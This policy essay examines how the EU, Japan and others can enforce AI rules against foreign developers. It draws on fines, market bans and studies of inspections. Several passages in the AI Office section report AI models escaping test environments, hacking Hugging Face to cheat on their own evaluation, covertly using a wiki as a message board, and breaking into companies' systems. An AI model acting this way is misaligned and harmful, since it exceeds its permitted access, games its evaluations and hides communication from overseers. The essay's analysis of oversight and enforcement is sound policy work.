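A country can make rules about foreign conduct that affects it, but its officials can't use their powers on another state's territory without permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice drew this distinction in the *Lotus* case (1927), after Turkey prosecuted a French ship's officer for a collision on the high seas. Turkey could try him because he had sailed on to Constantinople. If he had gone home to France, Turkish police could not have arrested him there.

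An AI regulator's first difficulty is delivering documents, because an order usually binds a company only once the company has received it. In 2008, Japan's Fair Trade Commission tried to send the mining company BHP Billiton a demand for information about its planned takeover of its rival Rio Tinto. BHP refused the papers, so the Commission posted a public notice, which counts as delivery abroad after six weeks. This solves the legal problem, but six weeks is far too long if a model is attacking hospitals.

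Evidence is harder to get from developers based abroad. Officials can write to a company in San Francisco, but without American help they can't enter its offices or make its engineers answer questions. A Chinese developer might break Chinese law by replying, since the country's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without government approval. It is unclear whether the EU's AI Office counts as such a body, but a cautious company would ask the Chinese government before replying.

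Collecting fines abroad is even harder. American courts have traditionally refused to collect penalties for foreign governments, and Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." The Commission can enforce its fines through the national courts of EU member states, but only against assets it can find there, such as a bank account or money that European customers owe the developer.

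The threat of prison would also deter a manager in California less than one in Tokyo. Faisal reports that individuals could face up to a year in prison. Japan's extradition treaty with the United States covers only offences punishable by more than one year, so an offence with a one-year maximum would not qualify.

### The EU's authorised representative

Under Article 2, the AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Selling access to European customers is enough, even if the developer trained the model in Texas and runs it there.

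To make such companies easier to reach, the Act requires them to appoint an authorised representative established in the Union. They must do so by written mandate before placing a general-purpose AI model on the market (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). Friedl (2025) notes that EU law already uses such representatives for data protection, online platforms and medical devices.

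A foreign provider's representative in the EU checks that the provider has written its technical documentation and met its other duties. The representative keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, answers the AI Office's requests for information and cooperates with investigations. The AI Office can therefore deliver a demand to the representative within the EU without asking a foreign government for help.

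A developer's EU representative does not have to pay the developer's fines. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines only against providers, whereas under the Digital Services Act a platform's representative can itself be liable. A developer could therefore appoint a small firm that has a postal address but no assets worth seizing.

The representative must also resign if it has reason to think that the developer is breaking the Act, and tell the AI Office why. This warns officials and discourages representatives from covering up for their clients, but the AI Office may lose its European contact just as a dispute begins. The Act would work better if the representative had to stay until the developer appointed a new one.

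There is an exception for open-source models. According to *Article 54*, a provider does not need a representative if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the architecture and use, unless the model presents systemic risk. Some capable models may fit this exception. The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 under such a licence in January 2025. It built R1 on a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and that it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about

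6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

That is a third of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Unless the Commission designated such a model as posing systemic risk, its developer would probably not need a representative, even though officials would struggle to contact a developer in China with no European office.

### How Japan would treat foreign providers

Japan's 2025 law does not specify whether it applies to foreign companies, but Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* reports that discussions in parliament indicated that it would. The question had little practical effect because the law carries no penalties. Law.asia's *Roadmap for regulating artificial intelligence in Japan* reports that the experts who did the preparatory work for the law had already argued against leaving out foreign companies, since they supply most of the AI used in Japan.

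The 18 November draft states that foreign services should "naturally" be covered if people in Japan use them to a certain extent. A week earlier, SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary that develops Japanese language models, had asked for rules that work the same way wherever a provider or its servers are located. According to 日本時事新聞, the company argued that if the rules did not reach services from abroad, the burden would fall on companies that take precautions in Japan.

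Members of the working group had raised the same worry in October. After the second meeting, 日本時事新聞 listed the question of how to make foreign providers comply among those left for later meetings. The 18 November draft specifies which foreign providers the law should cover, but not how officials would make them comply.

The worry that the law would burden Japanese developers while foreign rivals ignore it is reasonable but probably a little exaggerated. The draft's capability test would exclude most Japanese developers for now, so they would face few new burdens. The American companies that spoke at the hearing also have offices in Tokyo. The law would be unfair if a Japanese company's models became powerful enough to be covered while a foreign rival with millions of Japanese users and no office in Japan ignored it.

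A local representative would help in that case, but there is no sign that the government has proposed one. The requirement is not among the five matters that the 18 November draft would put into law, and the news reports on the 27 November outline do not mention it. The omission is surprising because Japan's Telecommunications Business Act already makes foreign operators register and appoint a local representative, even if they have no physical infrastructure in Japan, as Chambers explains. South Korea's AI law also requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a domestic representative, and it treats the representative's violations of the law as the company's own.

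Japan has also shown that it can get foreign technology companies to register. Its Companies Act has long required foreign companies that do continuous business in Japan to appoint a representative there and register, but many technology firms had not complied. In March 2022, the justice and communications ministries asked 48 of them to register. One purpose was to help victims of online abuse, who otherwise had to send court papers overseas before they could sue a platform. In June, the Justice Ministry referred seven companies to a court for fines. Google, Meta and Microsoft registered that year.

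The maximum fine was only 1 million yen, so the companies presumably registered to keep good relations with the government. Their registration suggests that foreign developers would comply with easy duties, such as appointing a representative, but it is weaker evidence that they would obey an order to suspend a profitable service.

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells a search engine for them, mainly to American police forces. A user uploads a picture of a stranger and gets matching photos with links to where they appeared. The company says it has more than 50 billion images (Fortune, 2024). Many show Europeans who never agreed to be included, so data protection authorities in five countries fined the company.

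| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for disobeying the first decision | 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

There are no reports of the authorities collecting any of Clearview's fines. The investigative news outlet Solomon (2025) found that Clearview had not paid them and apparently had not deleted Europeans' data. In October 2025, the Austrian campaign group noyb said the fines were still unpaid. The British fine differs slightly because Clearview challenged it in court. A tribunal cancelled it in 2023, but a higher tribunal sided with the regulator in October 2025.

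The usual tools achieved little in the Dutch case. The regulator imposed four orders as well as the fine, with further payments of up to about €5 million if Clearview disobeyed. It also found that Clearview had broken the law by not appointing an EU representative, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice, *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. The duty to appoint a representative evidently has little effect on a company that has already decided to ignore the law.

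Clearview did not file an objection to the Dutch data protection authority's fine, and so lost its right to appeal. Its chief legal officer called the decision "unenforceable", according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). He has been right so far, because Clearview has no European office to search and no known European assets to seize, and its main customers are in America.

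European officials and campaigners have since looked for other targets. The Dutch regulator warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could be fined for using Clearview, a sensible step because they are within its jurisdiction. It also considered holding the company's directors personally liable. PPC Land reports that noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers on 28 October 2025. A conviction would not make an American court collect any fines, but it could deter managers from travelling to Austria.

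### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority had much more success with OpenAI. On 30 March 2023, it ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' personal data. The authority objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training its models on people's data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, though it had appointed a representative. The company blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day.

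On 12 April, the authority published a list of changes that would let ChatGPT return. OpenAI explained its use of data more clearly, gave Europeans a form to object to the use of their data for training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks, before the authority had collected any money. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, long after the main changes, and OpenAI contested the fine in court.

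The case is good evidence that a foreign developer will make small changes to its product to keep a market. OpenAI had to write some explanations and build a few web forms, but it did not have to retrain its model or give up its main use of personal data. The case is weaker evidence that a developer would obey an order to remove a profitable capability.

DeepSeek reacted differently in January 2025, when the same authority asked what personal data its chatbot collected. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores that week. People who had already downloaded it could still use it. DeepSeek earned little in Italy, so it had less reason than OpenAI to negotiate.

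### How far market access can replace a fine

The two Italian cases and Clearview fit a simple explanation, that a developer will obey if staying in the market is worth more than complying costs. Suppose the Japanese government orders safeguards that cost 5 billion yen a year. A developer that makes 20 billion yen in annual profit from Japan should comply, but a smaller rival that makes 2 billion would do better to leave. Clearview's profit from Europe is close to zero, so almost any order is too expensive for it to follow.

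Restricting market access is therefore probably the strongest sanction available against the largest developers, and much stronger than the fine reported for Japan. It is also easier to apply to developers abroad, because officials do not need a foreign court to stop local businesses from buying a service, and app stores and payment companies with local offices can help. For AI systems in the EU, general product law lets national authorities order internet companies to restrict access to a website if nothing else would remove a serious risk.

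The threat to shut off a model becomes harder to carry out as the model becomes more popular. When Italy lost access to ChatGPT in 2023, the service was four months old and few businesses relied on it. Shutting off a leading model now could stop software from working in hospitals, banks and government offices, so the developer may reasonably expect officials to back down. A regulator has more credible options if it can suspend one dangerous function, or stop the developer from taking new customers while existing ones look for a replacement.

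A developer may also withdraw voluntarily. In 2023, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada because a new law would have made it pay publishers for links. In 2024, it withheld the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 from European companies and individuals, after complaining that the EU's rules were unpredictable. In both cases, Meta gave up much less by withdrawing a product than it would have by leaving the market altogether.

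Leaving the market would punish the developer but might do little for safety. Criminals elsewhere could still use the model against a hospital in Osaka or Milan, and the local AI law would probably no longer cover the model. For dangers that cross borders, a regulator would usually prefer that the developer stay and fix the model.

### Blocked services and downloadable models

Users can often get round a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through another country, so a user in Milan can appear to be in Zurich. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of programmers in Italy and other European countries during Italy's ChatGPT ban. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for VPNs and use of Tor, a network that hides users'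 locations, rose at the same time.

The recovery suggests that many programmers quickly regained access to ChatGPT, though some may have returned to their old methods. A criminal could easily use a VPN to get around a block, so blocking offers little protection against the model. It still puts commercial pressure on the developer, because a bank or ministry is unlikely to build its systems on a service it can reach only through a VPN.

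Even commercial pressure is weaker when a developer's models are openly downloadable. A developer that gives its weights away earns nothing directly from each download, so it may lose little revenue if it loses a country's users. Nobody can recall the copies already downloaded, either. If DeepSeek's app is unavailable in Italy, an Italian company can still run DeepSeek's published models on a rented server.

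Officials can instead take action against the companies that put the model into products. The Commission's 2025 guidelines cover developers that clearly exclude the EU from their model's distribution. If a European firm builds a product on such a model and sells it in the EU anyway, the Commission treats the firm as the model's provider. Officials can then fine the firm, but it may know very little about how the developer trained the model or tested it for dangers. The Japanese draft has no similar rule.

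### American trade pressure

A developer's home government can also retaliate against enforcement. In February 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs against countries whose taxes, fines or rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. In August, he threatened further tariffs and limits on chip exports.

The pressure increased in December after the Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named the French AI developer Mistral as a possible target. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Act, from entering the United States. In February 2026, Reuters reported that the department had told its diplomats to lobby against foreign laws on how American technology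 companies handle data.

Even so, the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business in September 2025, less than two weeks after Trump's August threat. But the EU's trade commissioner had reportedly delayed the decision for several days because of the tariff talks. A delay of a few days could matter far more in an emergency involving an AI model than in an advertising case that has run for years.

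Japan is more exposed to US pressure because it depends on the United States for its defence and much of its trade. Even so, its smartphone law for Apple and Google took full effect on schedule. South Korea made a broader concession in November 2025, promising the United States that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies.

The Japanese AI bill could attract similar complaints because its drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, as Jiji Press reported. The best defence is a capability test that would apply equally to a Japanese or Chinese model. California and New York also have safety laws for the same companies, which makes it harder for the US government to present safety duties as an attack on American business. An order to shut down an American company's main model would be much more provocative than a duty to report incidents, and Japanese ministers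 would probably hesitate to approve it.

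## Evidence on whether inspections, orders and fines change behaviour

It is too early to know whether penalties under AI laws make frontier developers safer. By 6 December 2026, the European Commission had sent developers many questions, but there were no reports of it ordering a change to a model or fining anyone under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Better evidence comes from fines on technology companies under other laws, and from studies of factories, paper mills and day-care centres. In those studies, inspections reduced workplace injuries but barely reduced pollution. Fines mainly changed the behaviour of companies that saw another company fined, and a very small fine made behaviour worse.

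### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data.

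These were mild requests, each titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a company that ignores one receives another before it risks a fine for not replying. A developer that wants to stall can therefore wait for the second request.

By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on their own evaluation. On 5 September, OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), the Commission acknowledged receiving an incident report about the wiki but would not say when it had arrived. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly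 known about the agents' use of the wiki for weeks, so without that date outsiders can't judge whether the company reported it "without undue delay".

In October, the Commission sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

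| Power under the AI Act | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Information requests, Article 91 | First sent on 24 August; OpenAI and Anthropic received requests in October |
| Model evaluations, Article 92 | None reported; the EU's cybersecurity agency has tested Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, apparently outside this procedure |
| Corrective measures, Article 93 | None reported; on 11 September a spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases |
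| Fines, Article 101 | None reported |

It is hard to tell whether enforcement has changed what developers do. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations in October, but either bad publicity or the Commission's questions could explain that. The copyright requests offer a clearer test, because officials know which companies had not published a training-data summary by August and can count how many have done so since. The Commission should publish that number.

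### Whether the Act covers accidents in testing

The first enforcement case may depend on whether the AI Act applies to a model that escapes from a test. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this problem in October, and Stanciuc notes that legal experts doubted that the Act applied because the incidents happened during tests. The Commission may argue that the developers failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research.

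The exemption should not protect a test of a model that customers in Europe can already use, but an unreleased model is a harder case. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and the developers thought their models were in a simulation. The Commission could reasonably reply that the Act's preamble expects providers to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but a court might give more weight to the exemption itself.

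Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had guessed login details and entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). If the exemption covers such tests, the Commission could not fine a developer for some of the most serious incidents known so far. Developers would also have a reason to do their riskiest work before release.

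### California, New York and South Korea

New York's law is not yet in force, and South Korea's grace period rules out fines until at least late January 2027.

California's attorney general has been able to sue large AI developers since January 2026. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

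The dispute was partly about wording. OpenAI said its framework required the safeguards only if a model combined strong hacking ability with the ability to work alone for long periods. The Midas Project thought hacking ability was enough. Because developers write the promises that SB 53 enforces, they can benefit from any ambiguity in them. The attorney general could reduce this problem by asking companies to clarify vague passages before they release a model.

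### How many people enforce the rules

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most people in the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan counted 36 people in the unit in late July. The two figures may differ because they include different kinds of staff.

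A second unit handles regulation and compliance. Together the two units have 71 people, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The current staff amounts to a little over two officials for each of the 30 or more companies that received copyright questions, and these officials have other work too. The new posts would bring the total to about 111. A report by the Swiss think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

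The EU AI Office has had difficulty filling posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. That would have brought the total to about 160, well above the figure in the later parliamentary reply. The Office has still attracted some respected researchers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

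A small office depends heavily on what developers and outsiders tell it. In August, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, had complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build on other firms' models. These channels cost much less than hiring more inspectors, but staff still have to read the complaints.

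### The fines on X and OpenAI

The Commission's case against X shows that a fine can take about two years. The Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025. It found that X's blue checkmarks misled users, because anyone could buy one without X properly checking who they were. It also found that X's archive of advertisements was inadequate and that the company obstructed researchers who wanted public data.

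The Commission had told X its preliminary conclusions in July 2024. X kept selling the checkmarks for the 17 months between that warning and the fine, even though it risked a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026.

TikTok reacted differently to the same law. In April 2024, the Commission opened proceedings over a scheme that rewarded TikTok Lite users for watching videos, and said it might suspend the scheme within days. TikTok voluntarily suspended it two days later. In August, it made a binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the EU permanently. The case took 105 days and ended without a fine.

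TikTok and X faced the same maximum percentage fine, so the size of the possible fine does not explain the difference. TikTok gave up a new scheme in two countries, whereas X would have had to redesign a product it sold worldwide. TikTok also faced an immediate threat.

Italy's €15 million fine on OpenAI supports the same explanation. It came about 21 months after the order that had led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within four weeks. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, so it brought in no money.

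Three prominent cases can't establish a general rule, but they all suggest that regulators should use fast, provisional measures when a danger is urgent. A fine could still help by making other companies take the next order seriously.

### Random inspections in California

The effect of workplace inspections is hard to measure. Officials often visit a workplace because it has just had an accident. An unusually bad year is likely to be followed by a more normal one, so injuries would fall after the visit even if the inspectors did nothing.

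California avoided this problem by randomly choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, compared 409 workplaces inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar, eligible ones that were not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

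This is some of the best evidence that inspections prevent harm, but it does not separate the effect of a visit from that of a penalty, since inspectors could fine companies for what they found. Amelia Haviland and colleagues studied this in Pennsylvania factories in 2012. At factories with 20 to 250 workers, injuries fell by 19% to 24% a year in the two years after an inspection that led to a penalty. They found no such effect after inspections without a penalty. The factories were not chosen at random, and those that received penalties probably had more faults to fix, so the comparison is weaker than the Californian one.

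### Extra inspections in Gujarat

More inspections do not always improve compliance much. In an experiment published as *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants, out of 960 in the study. They assigned the extra visits at random. The plants in that group complied only slightly more often than the others.

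The researchers concluded that the extra inspections, which were assigned at random, went to the wrong plants. When officials chose where to go, they visited half the plants less than once a year and might visit the dirtiest ten times. They saved their harshest punishments, such as closing a plant, for extreme polluters, and the random visits found fewer of these. The researchers estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

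This suggests that an AI regulator should concentrate on developers it has reason to distrust. The Gujarat officials could do this because they knew the plants they regulated. The AI Office is still gathering that kind of knowledge, and a developer that looks safe may just have disclosed less. A few random checks would help officials find out whether their suspicions are accurate.

An earlier experiment by the same four researchers is equally relevant because outside evaluators already do much of the testing of frontier models. Plants in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) covered 473 plants. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat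 some of the measurements. These auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

AI evaluators may be more honest than those auditors were, but many depend on developers for access or income. The European rules reduce this dependence by letting the Commission choose and pay its own experts. Japan could do the same if AISI needed outside help.

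### Fines that other companies notice

A fine can change the behaviour of a company's competitors more than that of the company itself. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward compared the pollution records of more than 200 large American pulp and paper mills before and after regulators fined a mill in the same state. One additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of that reduction came from mills that had not been fined, apparently because they now expected the regulator to be tougher.

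The study was not an experiment, and states may fine more when they are also becoming stricter in other ways, though the researchers tried to account for this. They also found that non-monetary penalties, such as formal warning letters, had no detectable effect.

This result raises doubts about the Japanese outline, which is not yet a bill in parliament and would begin with recommendations. A recommendation might work better than an American warning letter because an order and a penalty can follow. But Japan would fine developers only for disobeying the government, not for weak safeguards. Other developers would learn from these fines to obey orders, but might learn much less about building safe models before an order arrives.

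Publicity could partly make up for this. In *Regulation by Shame* (2020), Matthew Johnson, who also worked on the California inspection study, examined press releases about large workplace safety fines. After a release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. He estimated that the agency would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement. So Faisal's report that Japan might name disobedient companies, if correct, is more important than it looks. Naming would work best if the government explained what the company had done wrong, so that others could check for the same fault.

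### A fine that made things worse

Small fines can encourage the behaviour they are meant to stop. For *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to wait with children whose parents arrived late. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than $3, for parents who were at least ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres roughly doubled over the next few weeks, while the four centres without a fine saw no such rise. When the six centres dropped the fine 12 weeks after introducing it, lateness did not fall.

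One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Another is that parents had not known what would happen if they were often late, and learned when the centres announced the fine that the worst consequence was only a small charge.

The second explanation fits AI companies better, because their lawyers will look up the maximum penalty. The day-care fine was about 0.7% of the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. The maximum penalty that Faisal reports for Japan would be proportionally smaller, at about 0.03% of a month's turnover for a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion.

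The Israeli study involved only ten day-care centres and a fairly trivial offence. A criminal conviction is more serious than a charge for late pick-up, and paying the fine does not cancel the order. The study suggests that a government should be wary of adding a token fine to a duty that companies already take seriously for other reasons, but it is no argument against large fines.

### What carries over to frontier AI

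The studies measured common events, such as injuries and illegal discharges, at hundreds of sites. Frontier AI has only a few important developers, and its worst potential harms may never have happened before. Even a useful inspection programme might therefore have no visible effect on the number of disasters.

Suppose the leading developers have ten serious incidents a year between them, and inspections reduce that number by 9.4%, as in California. There would be about one fewer incident a year. Chance alone would typically move the total by about three, since √10 ≈ 3.2. To distinguish the effect from chance at the usual 95% level, researchers would need roughly

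1.96² × (10 + 9.06) / 0.94² ≈ 83

years of records before the inspections began and another 83 years afterwards.

Regulators should therefore measure things that happen more often. They could track how many days a developer takes to fix a known fault, how many attack requests get past its safeguards, or how soon it reports an incident. These are imperfect measures of safety, because a developer can improve on them without becoming much safer. But officials would at least know within months whether their work had any effect.

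The small number of developers is also an advantage, because the effect on competitors that Shimshack and Ward found could be strong. The big AI companies watch one another closely and employ lawyers who will read every enforcement decision, so a single well-explained decision against OpenAI would probably influence Anthropic and Google within days.

A factory that installs a filter after an inspection may benefit from it for years, but an AI developer can replace its model and safeguards within a few months. A corrective order should therefore also apply to later models with the same fault.

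Announced tests may change behaviour only while they are under way. Many American air-quality monitors run only every sixth day, on a published schedule. Eric Zou used satellite measurements in *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) to show that air pollution was about 1.6% lower on the monitored days. The average effect was small, but it suggests that some polluters or local officials responded to the schedule. An AI developer could switch a safeguard back on before an announced test much more easily than a factory could change its output.

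### Regulators who know less than developers

Banking may be a better comparison than paper mills, because bank supervisors, like regulators of frontier AI, deal with a few complex companies and try to prevent rare disasters. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from supervisors, with banks of the same size in districts with bigger rivals. It found that the closely supervised banks held safer loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less.

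Some researchers want to apply this approach to AI. Peter Wills, in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), argues for supervisors who follow a developer's work continuously and can adjust what they ask for as the technology changes. Officials who knew a company well would be quicker to notice a vague answer or a missing test. They might also become too friendly with it, particularly if they hoped to work there later. Banking regulators have struggled with this problem for decades, and supervision did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

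In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose relying more on private auditors. They describe four levels of assurance. The lowest is a short review with limited access, and the highest is continuous checking designed to catch a company that is deceiving its auditor. Private auditors could bring in expertise that governments can't hire quickly. Given the experience in Gujarat, though, a regulator should check some of the results itself if developers choose and pay their auditors.

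Jennifer Wang and colleagues studied what AI companies do when nobody can penalise them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), they scored 16 companies on the commitments those companies had made in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%. The researchers used public information, so a company with strong security that it kept secret could have received an unfairly low score. Even so, the results are a good reason for regulators to check security directly.

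An open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises, makes a similar case. Its signatories, who include the AI researcher Stuart Russell, point out that the Act's most demanding duties rely heavily on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. A sensible start would be to repeat a small, randomly chosen share of each developer's safety tests every year. If a developer reported 200 results and misstated 10 of them, repeating 40 chosen at random would have about a 90% chance of catching at least one misstated result.
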